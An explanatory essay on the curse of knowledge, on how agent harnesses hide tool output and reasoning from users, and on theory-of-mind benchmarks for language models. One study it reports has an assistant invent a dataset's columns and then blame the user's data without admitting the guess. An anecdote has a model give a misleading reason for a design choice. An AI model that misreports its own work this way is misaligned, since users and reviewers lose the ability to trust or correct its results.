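# When AI Assistants Assume Their Users Share Their Context

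## What the failure is and what is known of it in people

AI assistants often write as if their users had seen what they have seen, such as the results of commands, files opened an hour ago, and labels the assistant made up along the way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described this habit in one of them. People make a similar error, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Someone who knows a thing tends to overestimate how far others know it too. Psychologists have studied this tendency in one form or another since the 1970s.

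The following message is invented. A user has asked a coding agent to find out why a program's tests sometimes fail, has gone off to do something else, and comes back to read:

> Went with option B. The flake from run 3 was the same race, so I dropped the shim.

Suppose that "option B" is the second of three repairs the agent listed while it worked. A flake is a test that passes on one run and fails on the next though nobody has changed the code, and this one failed the third time the agent ran the tests. A race is a fault that depends on which of two processes finishes first, and "the same race" refers back to one in a different file. The shim is a few lines of stopgap code that the agent added forty minutes earlier and has now removed. Each phrase refers to something specific in the record of the work, but the user has seen none of that record and cannot tell whether the problem is gone,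 what has changed in the program, or whether "dropped" means deleted or never finished.

An agent is a model that works through many steps with little help from the user, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Its context is all the text it can draw on when it writes its next words, including instructions and earlier messages. Much of that text is tool output, which the model receives when it runs a command, opens a file or searches. The failure in run 3 appeared in tool output. The list with option B was in the hidden reasoning, text that a model writes to itself before answering and that the user sees only as a summary or not at all. The earlier race may have come from a subagent, a second model instance that the agent starts and gives part of the task. The harness is the software around the model that runs its tools and controls what appears on the user's screen.

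### Defining the failure

Every message takes some facts for granted. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker called these presuppositions, and *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) quotes his remark that a speaker "assumes that the members of his audience presuppose everything that he presupposes". The failure occurs when this assumption is wrong and a message takes for granted a fact that its reader does not have ready for use.

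This definition covers the message and its reader, not what went on in the writer. We can therefore identify the failure in a model's message without knowing whether models have anything like the human bias, which needs separate experiments. An unseen reference is a phrase that the reader could understand only from something they never saw. The invented message has four of them in eighteen words.

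A fact can be missing from R for three reasons. First, the reader may never have seen it, as with option B. Second, the fact may have appeared, but the reader missed it or forgot it. The output of run 3 might have scrolled up the screen among four hundred other lines, or the user might have read about the shim before lunch and forgotten it. Third, the reader may remember the fact but lack the expertise to use it. A shop owner who asks an agent to fix the shop's website could have the whole log open and still not know what a race condition is. Showing the fact on the screen addresses only the first reason.

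None of this makes the message untrue. If the agent had left the shim in place, the last clause would be false and would mislead even a reader who had followed every step. Deliberate concealment is also different, because the writer leaves a fact out so that the reader will not learn it. Innocent omission can look the same to the reader, which is one reason to care about it. A writer can also make the reverse error and explain too much, for example by telling a senior engineer what a test is. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) restates the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of Quantity, under which a speaker should say as much as the purpose of the exchange requires and no more. The maxim rules out both errors. How much to say depends on R, so a writer cannot get it right by adjusting length alone.

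### What experiments on people have found

The term "curse of knowledge" comes from economics. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) credit it to Robin Hogarth. Their paper, *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tests the standard economic assumption that a better-informed party can work out what a less-informed party will think. They gave 51 students at the Wharton business school profiles of eight real companies, with earnings up to 1979, and asked them to predict earnings per share for 1980. Two months later they ran two markets of nine students each. These traders saw the same profiles plus the true 1980 figure, and traded assets that paid a dividend equal to the first group's average prediction. To price the assets correctly, a trader had to disregard the true figure.

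Let I₀ be what the first group knew and I₁ the same information plus the outcome. The best forecast of earnings X from the smaller set is E(X|I₀), and an informed person who forecasts the uninformed forecast ought to arrive at exactly that. Camerer and colleagues modelled what people do instead as a weighted average:

E[E(X|I₀)|I₁] = w·E(X|I₁) + (1 − w)·E(X|I₀)

A w of 0 means there is no bias, and a w of 1 means the informed person acts as if everyone knew the outcome. If the first group expected $3.00 a share and the true figure was $4.00, a trader who guesses that the group expected $3.50 has a w of 0.5.

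Prices in both markets settled between the two extremes. Another 32 business students in Chicago made the same guesses without trading and earned a dollar for each close guess. Thirteen of them learned the right answer after each guess, and they were no less biased than the nineteen who did not. Trading cut the bias by about half, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Camerer and colleagues attributed this to the less biased traders, who seemed to have a rough sense that they were less biased and acted somewhat more often than the rest. So the improvement came partly from other people's better judgment, and someone writing a message alone doesn't have that help.

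One of their illustrations suggests how the bias arises. The profile of a company called Diamond Shamrock mentioned that an acquisition had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would matter less in 1980. Earnings then rose from $3.37 to $3.66. A reader who knows about the rise sees the 30 cents as the obvious clue and can easily suppose that any careful reader would have added it back, but without that knowledge it is one remark among many. Someone who has found the one line in a log that explains a crash is in the same position as the reader who knows about the rise.

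In the best-known demonstration, from 1990, the Stanford psychologist Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of a familiar tune on a table while a listener tried to name it. Listeners got 3 of 120 tunes, or 2.5%, according to the newsletter The Ruffian. After the tappers had tapped, but before the listeners guessed, Newton asked the tappers for the odds of success, and they said 50%. The listeners heard only the taps, without the melody the tappers had in mind.

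Telling speakers that their listeners lack the needed knowledge does not seem to stop them from overestimating how well they are understood. In the experiments of *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, native speakers of Mandarin overestimated how well Americans understood what they said in Chinese, even after learning that these listeners knew no Chinese. They expected less understanding from the Americans (50%) than from Chinese listeners (70%), according to figures quoted in Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* (2022), but their estimate for the Americans was still 15 percentage points too high.

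Other evidence points to a much weaker effect. In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), Susan Birch and Paul Bloom told adults a story about a girl, Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister Denise moves the violin and rearranges the containers, so that a red one is where the blue one was. Participants then estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. Knowledge that Vicki could not have had affected their answers. Those who knew the violin was in the red container gave a 34% chance that she would look there first, compared with 23% among those who knew only that Denise had moved it somewhere.

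Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the study seven times with 3,074 people in all. The original difference was 0.47 standard deviations. Across the seven repetitions it was 0.20, and an experiment of the original size, with about 50 people per group, would have had roughly a 17% chance of detecting an effect that small. In one repetition, people who knew that the violin was in a purple container also gave red a higher rating, as did people whose version of the story never mentioned moving the violin. Some of the effect may therefore come from the shuffled containers. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt doubt that a bias of this size matters much in daily life, but Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, found it again in experiments with about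 1,300 people.

Tappers may be so far off, and readers of the violin story hardly off at all, because the two tasks do not measure the same thing. *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning From Preschool to Old Age* (2021) compared errors about other people's false beliefs with hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once the outcome is known, that one had expected it. Both errors appeared across the lifespan, but they did not correlate. The violin task also includes an explicit question about Vicki's belief, a prompt that a person writing a message does not get.

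### Starting from one's own view

Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) propose in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* that people estimate another person's perspective by starting from their own and adjusting it step by step until the result seems plausible for that person. Because they stop at the first plausible estimate, it tends to fall at the end of the plausible range closest to their own view.

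In their first study, 70 students read short stories about a man called Tom and then heard a message he had left in a flat voice on a friend's answering machine, such as a recommendation of a comedian. In one version of the story Tom had loved the show, and in the other he had hated it, which made the same recording sarcastic. Some students judged what Tom meant, on a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic). Their averages were 0.61 for the bad evenings and −0.52 for the good ones, a gap of 1.13. The others predicted how the friend, who knew nothing of Tom's evening, would take the message. Their averages were 0.34 and −0.27, a gap of 0.61. The friend hears the same recording either way, so this gap should have been zero. The students corrected for what they knew, but only a little under half as much as they should have. In the formula of Camerer and colleagues, this gives a w of about 0.54.

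Further studies in the series fit the idea that the correction takes effort. The bias grew when people had to answer quickly and shrank when they had an incentive to be accurate. The market experiments, which people often cite as proof that money does not help, do not contradict the incentive result. Camerer and colleagues paid all their participants, so they had no unpaid group for comparison. Their result shows that the bias persists when people are paid, but not whether payment reduces it.

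These experiments on earnings, tunes and violins all measured people's predictions about other minds, not their writing. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls the curse of knowledge "the single best explanation of why good people write bad prose", in a passage that the blog Conversable Economist reproduces. His claim is plausible, but it is an inference from such experiments.

### Common ground and grounding

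Conversation breaks down less often than these misjudgments would suggest. This is largely because people rely on what the psychologist Herbert Clark and his co-authors call common ground, which is what two parties both know and both know that they share, and on grounding, the work of building and checking it as they talk. In an exchange that Clark and Brennan analyse, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She answers "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she says no. On their account, Alan's words were a presentation, and his contribution, asking the question, was complete only with Barbara's acceptance, the evidence that she had understood well enough for the purpose at hand.

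Before that point, the hearer may not have noticed that anyone spoke, caught the words, or grasped what the speaker meant. Speakers look for positive signs of understanding, such as a nod, steady attention, or a next remark that makes sense as a reply. Silence is poor evidence of understanding, and it is common after written messages. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan describes two men who arrange by e-mail to meet at a restaurant. If no reply comes, one of them may telephone, because the plan is not common ground until he hears back.

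Grounding also explains why terse messages are often harmless. Speakers regularly offer a rough phrase and let the listener's reaction show whether it will do, since this takes the pair less work than a perfect sentence would. If one programmer mentions "the same race" to another at the same desk, the listener can ask "which race?" and get an answer in two seconds. The method fails when asking is difficult, or when the reader doesn't realise there is anything to ask. Readers' sense of having understood is unreliable. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, the American listeners, too, believed they had understood far more of the Chinese than they had. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) found that Mandarin speakers overestimated their understanding more when listening to a related Chinese language than when listening to Spanish, because the familiar sound made them confident. A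 status message full of ordinary English words like "option" and "run" may give readers the same confidence.

People can't check every fact with a partner before relying on it, so they use rules of thumb to judge what they share, as In-Mind's *How on Earth Do People Understand Each Other in Everyday Conversation?* explains. Clark's work describes three main cues. Two people in the same room can assume that both saw a glass fall. Two people in the same conversation can assume that both remember what one of them said five minutes ago. Two members of the same community, such as two cardiologists, can assume that both know what a stent is. Each cue can mislead people, and each is weaker between a user and an agent. They are not in the same room, and a person who uses a coding agent may not be a programmer. They do share a conversation, but its messages may be a small part of the agent's context.

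## What an agent sees and what its user is shown

The harness sends one body of text to the model and puts a different, much smaller one on the user's screen.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), by the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin, describes this process in detail for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Codex harness keeps a list of items and sends the whole list to the model each time it needs a response. The model then either writes a message for the user or outputs a tool request, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it outputs a tool request, the harness runs the command, adds the request and the command's output to the end of the list, and sends the list again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model writes a message with no tool request, which ends the turn and returns control to the user.

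Each new list begins with an exact copy of the old one, so nothing drops out until the list grows too long. A line of output from the first minute is still in the model's input in the fortieth. A person who saw that line would probably have forgotten it by then.

### One session in order

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in which a user asks Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to fix a login bug. It gives a typical length in tokens (words or pieces of words) for each item in the context window and marks whether the user sees the item in full, in brief or not at all.

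Before the user types anything, the model receives 4,200 tokens of instructions from the operator, the company that runs the product. The user never sees them. The harness also loads 1,800 tokens from a file of project instructions without displaying them. Notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions load at this stage as well. Codex adds a description of what the agent may do without permission, any standing instructions, and the name of its working folder. The user's request comes after all this and is 45 tokens long in Anthropic's example.

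Next the model usually reasons about the request. Codex receives this reasoning encrypted, along with a short readable summary, and sends the encrypted version back to the model at the next step. Anthropic's system is similar. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting gives developers the raw reasoning. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. On Anthropic's recent models, the summary is blank unless the developer asks for it.

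Older Claude models lost the reasoning from previous turns as soon as the user sent a new message, but Claude Opus 4.5 and most Claude models since keep all of it in context. A label the model made up in its reasoning three requests ago may therefore still be available to it, although the user has never seen the label.

The model then starts to use tools. According to Anthropic, the user of the simulated session sees only "Read auth.ts" when the model opens the main login file, and a line with the number of tests passed when it runs the tests. The file adds 2,400 tokens to the model's context, and the test output adds 1,200. The user sees edits in full, as a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. A formatter that runs automatically after an edit adds 100 tokens that the user does not see. Together, the operator's instructions, the project file, the request, the login file, one edit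 of 600 tokens, the formatter and the test run come to 10,345 tokens. The user sees 645 of them in full, or about 6%. These are illustrative figures for a short task, and a longer one would include far more tool output.

Anthropic deliberately condenses what Claude Code displays. In February 2026 Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, explained that the product's first model could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. He said that newer models often ran for minutes, hours or days, and that users found the amount of output overwhelming. By then the default view showed lines like "Read 4 files", and users had to press a key to see the reasoning and the subagents' output. Some users objected. One had relied on the file names to see when the agent needed more information, and another asked what anyone was supposed to do with the number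 of files.

Each subagent has its own context, and its results reach the main agent as a single message, according to *Claude Code Prompt Anatomy* (2026). The main agent does not see the files the subagent read or the reasoning behind its conclusions. If the subagent's report refers to something the main agent has not seen, the main agent may repeat the reference to the user without being able to explain it.

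In a long session, the list eventually approaches the limit of how much text the model can take in at once. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the list with a shorter one. In an early version of Codex, the replacement was a written summary. It now includes an encrypted item, unreadable to the user, that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation. OpenAI's *Unlocking the Codex harness* describes how Codex also saves the history of events so that the user's program can redraw the timeline. A user may therefore be able to scroll up to a passage that the model now has only in condensed form.

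Compaction can also separate a label from its explanation. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* offers developers an instruction for compaction summaries, under which the model should keep names and exact wording but may cut its own explanations down to their conclusions. Such a summary could keep the label "Option B" but drop the description of it.

The table sets out what usually happens at each step. It combines the defaults of Codex and Claude Code, and other products differ.

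| Step | What enters the model's context | What reaches the user's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | Full text | Nothing |
| Project instructions and saved memory | Text of the files or notes | Usually nothing, unless the user opens the files |
| User's request | Full text | Full text |
| Hidden reasoning | Full text | A summary or nothing |
| Tool call | Full command | Often one line, or only a count |
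| Tool output | Full text in most cases | Often one line, such as the number of tests passed |
| Edit to a file | Full text of the change | The lines added and removed |
| Text between tool calls | Full text | Full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the model and settings |
| Subagent's work | One final report | A condensed line, with more behind a key press |
| Compaction | A shorter replacement for the earlier items | Often the original messages, still there to scroll through |
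| Final message | Full text | Full text |

### Text written between tool calls

Agents often write a sentence or two between tool calls, such as "The login test fails only for guest accounts, so I'm checking the guest settings." On several of Anthropic's models, the user does not receive these sentences as written, although the model has good reason to treat them as something it has told the user.

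*Fable 5 as an agent*, a blog post by Matrix from June 2026, reported soon after Claude Fable 5 came out that replies from agents were disappearing. Their responses instead contained a reworded summary, in a block of the kind normally used for reasoning. To test this, a Fable 5 session wrote four short stories, each followed by a trivial command, and then checked the saved transcript. Two stories appeared word for word, and the other two appeared only as reworded summaries. One of the summarized stories was about a notary who shortens an agreement on water rights and omits the warning never to use the west sluice. A neighbour later uses the sluice, which kills an orchard.

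Four trials in one session are weak evidence, but Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider that sells access to Claude, documents the same behaviour. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Anthropic's servers summarise the text that Fable 5 writes between tool calls and return it as a reasoning block, which is empty by default. Summarising starts only after the conversation contains a tool output, so an opening remark arrives as written. Short passages may also arrive unchanged, and the final answer always does. Customers cannot turn the summarising off.

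It still applies to later models, although Anthropic now documents it and gives developers some control. Anthropic calls these passages progress updates and says they are written for the person watching the agent. They come back as summaries or blanks on Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The default is still a blank, except in one low-reasoning mode of Sonnet 5.5. A newer setting, still in beta, shows the user the summary, normally a sentence or two, while keeping the reasoning hidden. Claude Opus 5 returns the same kind of text in full, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Developers who need the exact words on screen can have the model send them through a special tool.

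When the harness sends the conversation back for the next step, it includes the model's full note, not the summary the user saw. Suppose the model wrote, "There are two kinds of failure. Case 1 is expired passwords, and case 2 is guest accounts. I'll fix case 2." The summary might read, "Found the cause of the login failures and started on a fix." If the model then reports in its final message that case 2 is fixed, the user won't know what "case 2" means, even though the model defined it in a sentence meant for the user. The model can make this mistake without being careless, because a shared conversation is normally a good guide to common ground.

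In the invented message about option B, the user missed each of the four unseen references at a different step. The list of repairs was in hidden reasoning, so the user saw a summary of it at best, and that summary may have mentioned only the repair the agent chose. The screen reduced the output of run 3 to a count, and the agent had numbered the runs itself. If a subagent reported the earlier race, the user could have opened that report with a key press but had no reason to. The shim's code appeared on the screen as a diff while the user was away. If the agent used the word "shim" only in a note between tool calls, and that note came back blank, the user could scroll up and find the code without realising that it was the shim.

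### Why the model cannot tell from its context what the user saw

The model receives instructions, files, its own reasoning and the user's words as one stream of text. In Codex, each message in the stream has one of four roles (system, developer, user or assistant), which indicates how much weight the model should give the message but not who has seen it. Bolin lists several messages that Codex puts in the user role although the user did not type them for this request, including the description of the working folder. Anthropic's system also delivers tool outputs as user messages. The label "user" can therefore cover both a request the user just typed and a 2,400-token file they have never opened.

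A model can recognise a tool output by its format, but it can't tell from the format how much of the output appeared on the user's screen, because that depends on the product. The same Codex harness runs behind a command-line program, a cloud service and a code editor extension, each with its own display. Developers who build on Anthropic's models choose whether to show summaries of the reasoning. Even within one product, two users can have different settings.

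The harness could pass this information to the model. When the user changes the working folder or the agent's permissions during a session, Codex adds a message telling the model about the change. Bolin describes no similar message for output that the user has expanded, collapsed or scrolled past. Such messages would be of limited help, because software can record that a line was on the screen but not whether anyone read it.

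Without this information, models sometimes guess wrong. Anthropic warns developers that Fable 5.1 may run commands to "show" the user output that the product never displays, unless the developer tells it that the output is hidden. Anthropic also notes that users may not be getting the model's updates because the developer never requested them.

### Absent users, new sessions and later readers

The gap widens with time. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* tells developers to expect single requests that take many minutes and independent runs that last hours, and suggests that they check on the agent at intervals instead of waiting. A user who does this may return to a finished task without having watched any of it. In the list Bolin describes, the user's next message follows the agent's last one. Unless a harness adds the time, the list looks the same whether the user replied after thirty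 seconds or a night's sleep.

Saved memory carries the problem into new sessions. Anthropic recommends giving Fable 5 a place to record lessons from earlier runs, and suggests that developers have it review past sessions and write up the main themes. The user may not have read any of these notes. For example, suppose an agent records in March that a test server reports the wrong amount of free disk space. In June, a new session loads the note, and the agent tells the user that it "skipped the test server for the usual reason". The agent knows that reason only from the note, so a user who hasn't read the note won't know what the agent means.

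The model can also end up in the user's position. Anthropic explains that if a developer switches a conversation from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5, the text and tool calls carry over but the reasoning does not. Opus 5.5 may then find "went with option B" in an earlier assistant message with no list of options, and have to work out the meaning from the remaining text.

Other readers see even less than the user. Programmers usually review each other's changes before adding them to a shared program, and a reviewer may have only the changed code. In the online discussion *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output*, an anonymous programmer describes reviewing a colleague's change in which Claude Opus 4.8 had built a new feature as a separate, needlessly complicated module. When the reviewers asked why, the model replied that the module could later run and be tested on its own. They found the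 actual cause only after more questions. The model had misread a line recently added to the project's instruction file as forbidding it to extend the existing module.

The programmer thought that access to the model's reasoning would have revealed this at once. That may be true, but it is one person's account. Anthropic recommends keeping the instruction file in the project's main folder so that the whole team shares it, so the reviewers could probably have read the decisive line at any time, but they had no way to know that it was the one that mattered.

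### What users wrongly think the assistant can see

Users also make the opposite mistake and assume that an assistant has information it lacks. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for this in 11,429 conversations about Python programming. The conversations came from a free chat service that ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The service could not browse the web, run code, accept files or remember earlier conversations. The researchers used language models to pick out likely cases, checked these by hand, and found 450 conversations in which a request depended on an ability the service lacked.

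In 221 of these conversations, the user expected the assistant to read something on the internet, usually a page whose address they had pasted in. In another 84, the user asked it to run a program. Eight users assumed that it remembered a separate conversation, including one who had forgotten their own earlier instructions and asked for a reminder. Seven expected it to act on their own computer, for instance by copying code to the clipboard. The remaining cases were mostly requests for exact calculations or pictures. O'Brien and colleagues note that they saw only the requests, not users' beliefs, and that some users may just have been trying things out. The 450 conversations are about 4% of the total, but this is not a reliable rate, because the screening could miss cases and the researchers removed duplicates and some conversations in other languages.

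The assistant often failed to correct the mistake. It said outright that it could not do something in only about a quarter of the conversations about internet access. That figure comes from a count of set phrases, which probably misses some corrections. In one exchange, the user gave the address of a weather dataset and asked for a program to read it. The assistant could not open the address, so it guessed that the data had separate columns for the month, day and hour. The real file had a single column for date and time. When the program failed, the assistant told the user to check that the dataset had those columns, without mentioning that it had made them up.

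The user in that exchange took the dataset to be common ground, and the assistant's reply gave them no reason to doubt it. Saying that it could not open the link would have started to establish what they actually shared. In exchanges where the assistant did say this, some users pasted in the text they wanted it to read.

Many current agents can browse the web, run code and keep notes, so several of the most common assumptions in the study would now be correct. But users face a version of the model's difficulty, because products that look alike can do different things. Even in 2023, whether GPT-4 could run Python depended on the product and the subscription. What an agent remembers is even harder for users to judge. If a user asks an agent to "use the approach we agreed on Tuesday", the agent may have the full conversation, a compacted version, a one-line note or nothing. If it plausibly guesses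 what is missing, as the assistant did with the weather data, the user may not find out until the work comes back wrong.

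## Whether language models can tell what another person knows

An agent's context seldom records what its user has seen. Even with a perfect record, the agent would have to work out what the user knows and then write for someone who knows only that. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or wants. Models might refer to things the user hasn't seen because they lack this ability, or because they have it but don't use it while writing. If a model has the ability, an instruction to use it may be enough, but an instruction can't supply an ability the model lacks.

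### Stories about false beliefs

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) gives a typical version. Sally puts a toy on top of a bed and leaves the room, and Anne hides the toy under the bed. The question is where Sally will look first when she comes back. The correct answer is on top of the bed, because she did not see Anne move the toy. Small children tend to say "under the bed", where the toy really is. They start to get it right at about four, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025).

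Language models have passed tests like this since at least 2023, and researchers disagree about what that means. As Sarıtaş and colleagues describe the dispute, Michal Kosinski argued that we must either credit the models with theory of mind or rethink the tests. Tomer Ullman replied that we can consider a test valid and still be sceptical of a model that passes it. The training data probably contains many retellings of the Sally story, and Ullman found that trivial changes to such stories made models fail.

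To rule out memorised answers, Getachew and Saparov wrote a program that generates new stories. The characters move between rooms and see only what happens in the room they are in. GPT-4 answered the classic story correctly every time, but only 75% of new stories of the same length. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 fell from 100% to 87%. Twelve students averaged 96% on stories from the program.

Questions about what one character thinks another thinks, such as "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?", are harder. Common ground involves the same kind of nested beliefs. In an updated version of the study, with stories of 100 events, the scores of GPT-4 and the much newer GPT-5.4 differed by only 9% on such questions. Most models did better when Getachew and Saparov asked for the same fact without mentioning beliefs, for example where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the room with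 her. So at least some of the errors come from difficulty tracking beliefs, not just from losing track of events in a long story.

Because readers answer Birch and Bloom's violin story in percentages, it can detect a slight pull from their own knowledge that a right-or-wrong question about Sally would miss. In a paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave the story to three OpenAI models. The girl again leaves her violin in the blue container. In one version, the violin is now in another, unspecified container. In a second, it is in the red container, which now stands where the blue one had been. In the third, it is in the purple container, which stands somewhere else. The models estimated how likely the girl was to look first in each container.

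GPT-5 assigned the blue container a probability of almost exactly 100% in every version, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, so it showed no curse of knowledge. The adults in the original study assigned the blue container only 59% to 71%.

The two older models made errors that differed from the human error and from each other. GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container between 12% and 35% and spread the rest over the other containers, as if the question had been where the violin might be. GPT-4o gave the blue container 43% when the story did not say where the violin was and about 77% when it did, which is the reverse of the curse of knowledge. When the story gave the location and GPT-4o was still wrong, it usually put 100% on the container that now stood where the blue one had been, as if the girl would go by position rather than colour.

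GPT-5's result shows that a model can know a fact and set it aside when a question asks what someone else believes. But the result may be partly due to GPT-5's familiarity with such tasks. When Yongsatianchot asked it to predict how people would answer, GPT-5 mentioned research findings on such tasks in about half of its reasoning texts. It predicted that people would give blue 80% to 85%, which overestimated how well people do.

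### Naming a belief and acting on it

An agent writing a status message has to consider what its user knows without being asked about it. It must notice that this knowledge matters and write accordingly. Researchers have therefore built tests that require more than correctly stating what someone believes.

*FANToM*, by Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), was an early test to replace stories with conversations, parts of which some characters miss. It asks several types of question that depend on the same reasoning, so a model cannot seem competent by answering only one type well. The leading models of 2023 did significantly worse than people, even with step-by-step reasoning or extra training for the task.

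Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, distinguished more sharply between inferring what a person knows and using that inference. They collected 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles in a supermarket contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up and walks to the cashier. They asked models three questions. Is Mary aware of the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? And, given that she paid, was that reasonable? Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 21 models, including GPT-5, which a later version of the study added.

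| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

A score of 15% is far below what random guessing would give. When asked, GPT-4o almost always answered correctly that the characters did not know the hidden fact, yet it called most of their actions unreasonable, as if they had known it. The wording may explain part of this, since "reasonable" could also mean "wise, given the facts". The question about what Mary will do is not ambiguous in this way, and GPT-5 still answered it wrong more than a third of the time.

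Reasoning at length did not reliably help. In one story, Emily's toolbox contains a venomous snake, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour's main concern would be safety and predicted a call to animal control. Its reasoning never took into account that the neighbour could not see into the box.

Models did much better when Gu and colleagues put the model's own answer about awareness back into the prompt before asking the next question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% for predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% for judging it. GPT-4o reached 82.8% and 42.2% respectively. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had almost no effect, and GPT-4o's behaviour score fell from 49.5% to 47.3%. The models seem to have needed the prompt to state the specific fact (Mary does not know about the mould), and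 general advice to think about other people did not make them produce it.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, took up the question of missing against unused ability directly, with three small open models. On the SimpleToM stories, Llama-3.1-8B identified what characters knew 99.4% of the time and predicted their behaviour 28.9% of the time. A reminder alone raised the second figure to 63.2%. A reminder plus a brief round of training on a related question raised it to 69.7%. (Gu and colleagues had recorded 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model, so the exact size of the gap depends on how one collects the answers.)

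Unused ability seems to explain only part of this. Showing Llama a solved question from the same group of stories raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%. A solved question can also give away facts that the model would otherwise have to infer. On another test, about beliefs that change over time, Saxena and colleagues supplied tables of the characters' mental states, and the best of the three models still got only 42.2% right. They leave open whether the remaining errors reflect a real limit on the models' ability.

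### When the model is the better-informed party

In all these tests, a model reads about other people and picks an answer. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, instead had models speak for someone who knows less than they do. The set-up comes from video games, where software records who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character understands. The model speaking for a character receives this record and everything anyone has said.

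In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in the warehouse, within earshot of a character who doesn't know the language. A companion asks the character what the mechanics said. The character should reply that they were speaking a foreign language, but the model can interpret the Spanish, and the reply it writes for the character often mentions the mirror or the warehouse.

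A model might name the warehouse by luck, so every scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang counts how often replies contain the fact from their own scene and subtracts how often they contain the fact from the twin. If 70% of replies named the right fact and 3% named the twin's, the result would be 67 percentage points.

Across 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, the leak was 67 points for speech the character could not understand and 72 points for speech the character could not hear. In separate calls, ten of the 11 models correctly stated in at least 87% of scenes that the character could not understand the language. In those same scenes, the leak was still 68 points. Sometimes a single reply denied understanding the speech and then revealed part of it: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

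Most of the current commercial models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked at most 1 point in the four main conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9. In about 99% of control scenes they passed on what the character had been able to follow, so they did not avoid leaks by keeping quiet. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, leaking 26 points when the record only listed the character's languages and 36 when a label stated that the character had not understood. With high reasoning effort instead of low, its leakage in the languages-only condition fell from 26 points to 3.

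Extra reasoning did not help every model. For speech in an unknown language, it made no difference on average for the seven open-weight models Zhang compared, though GLM-4.7-Flash went from 63 points to 89. In one case, that model's reasoning included the fact that two people were gossiping in a language the character didn't understand, but its reply then revealed where the wallet was.

Small changes in the input had large effects on some models. Gemma-4-31B's leakage of information about unheard speech rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record. Changing four features of the prompt together raised leakage from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other four commercial models stayed at or below 1 point with both prompts.

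Zhang suggests that the leak comes partly from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports things the characters have missed. In support of this, models leaked almost as much when asked to act as the scene's author and write the character's line. If fiction is the cause, some of the effect may not carry over to an agent's report. The fault also differs slightly, because Zhang's characters reveal a fact they should not know, whereas an agent that writes "went with option B" assumes a fact it should have stated. Both cases require keeping one's own knowledge separate from someone else's. Zhang's models had an explicit record to help them do this, but an agent usually has no record of what its user has read.

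A clue-giving game comes closer to the agent's task, because a player has to choose words that a particular audience will understand. Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, had models play a version of the board game Dixit. One player picks a picture card and gives a clue to it, and the others try to find the card among several. The clue-giver scores only if some, but not all, of the others find it.

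Models mostly gave clues that everyone could solve. For a card showing a dragon with several heads, GPT-5 offered "Too many heads of department". About 75% of GPT-5's clues were this easy, as were 59% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In these cases the models underestimated what outsiders could work out, which is the opposite of the curse of knowledge.

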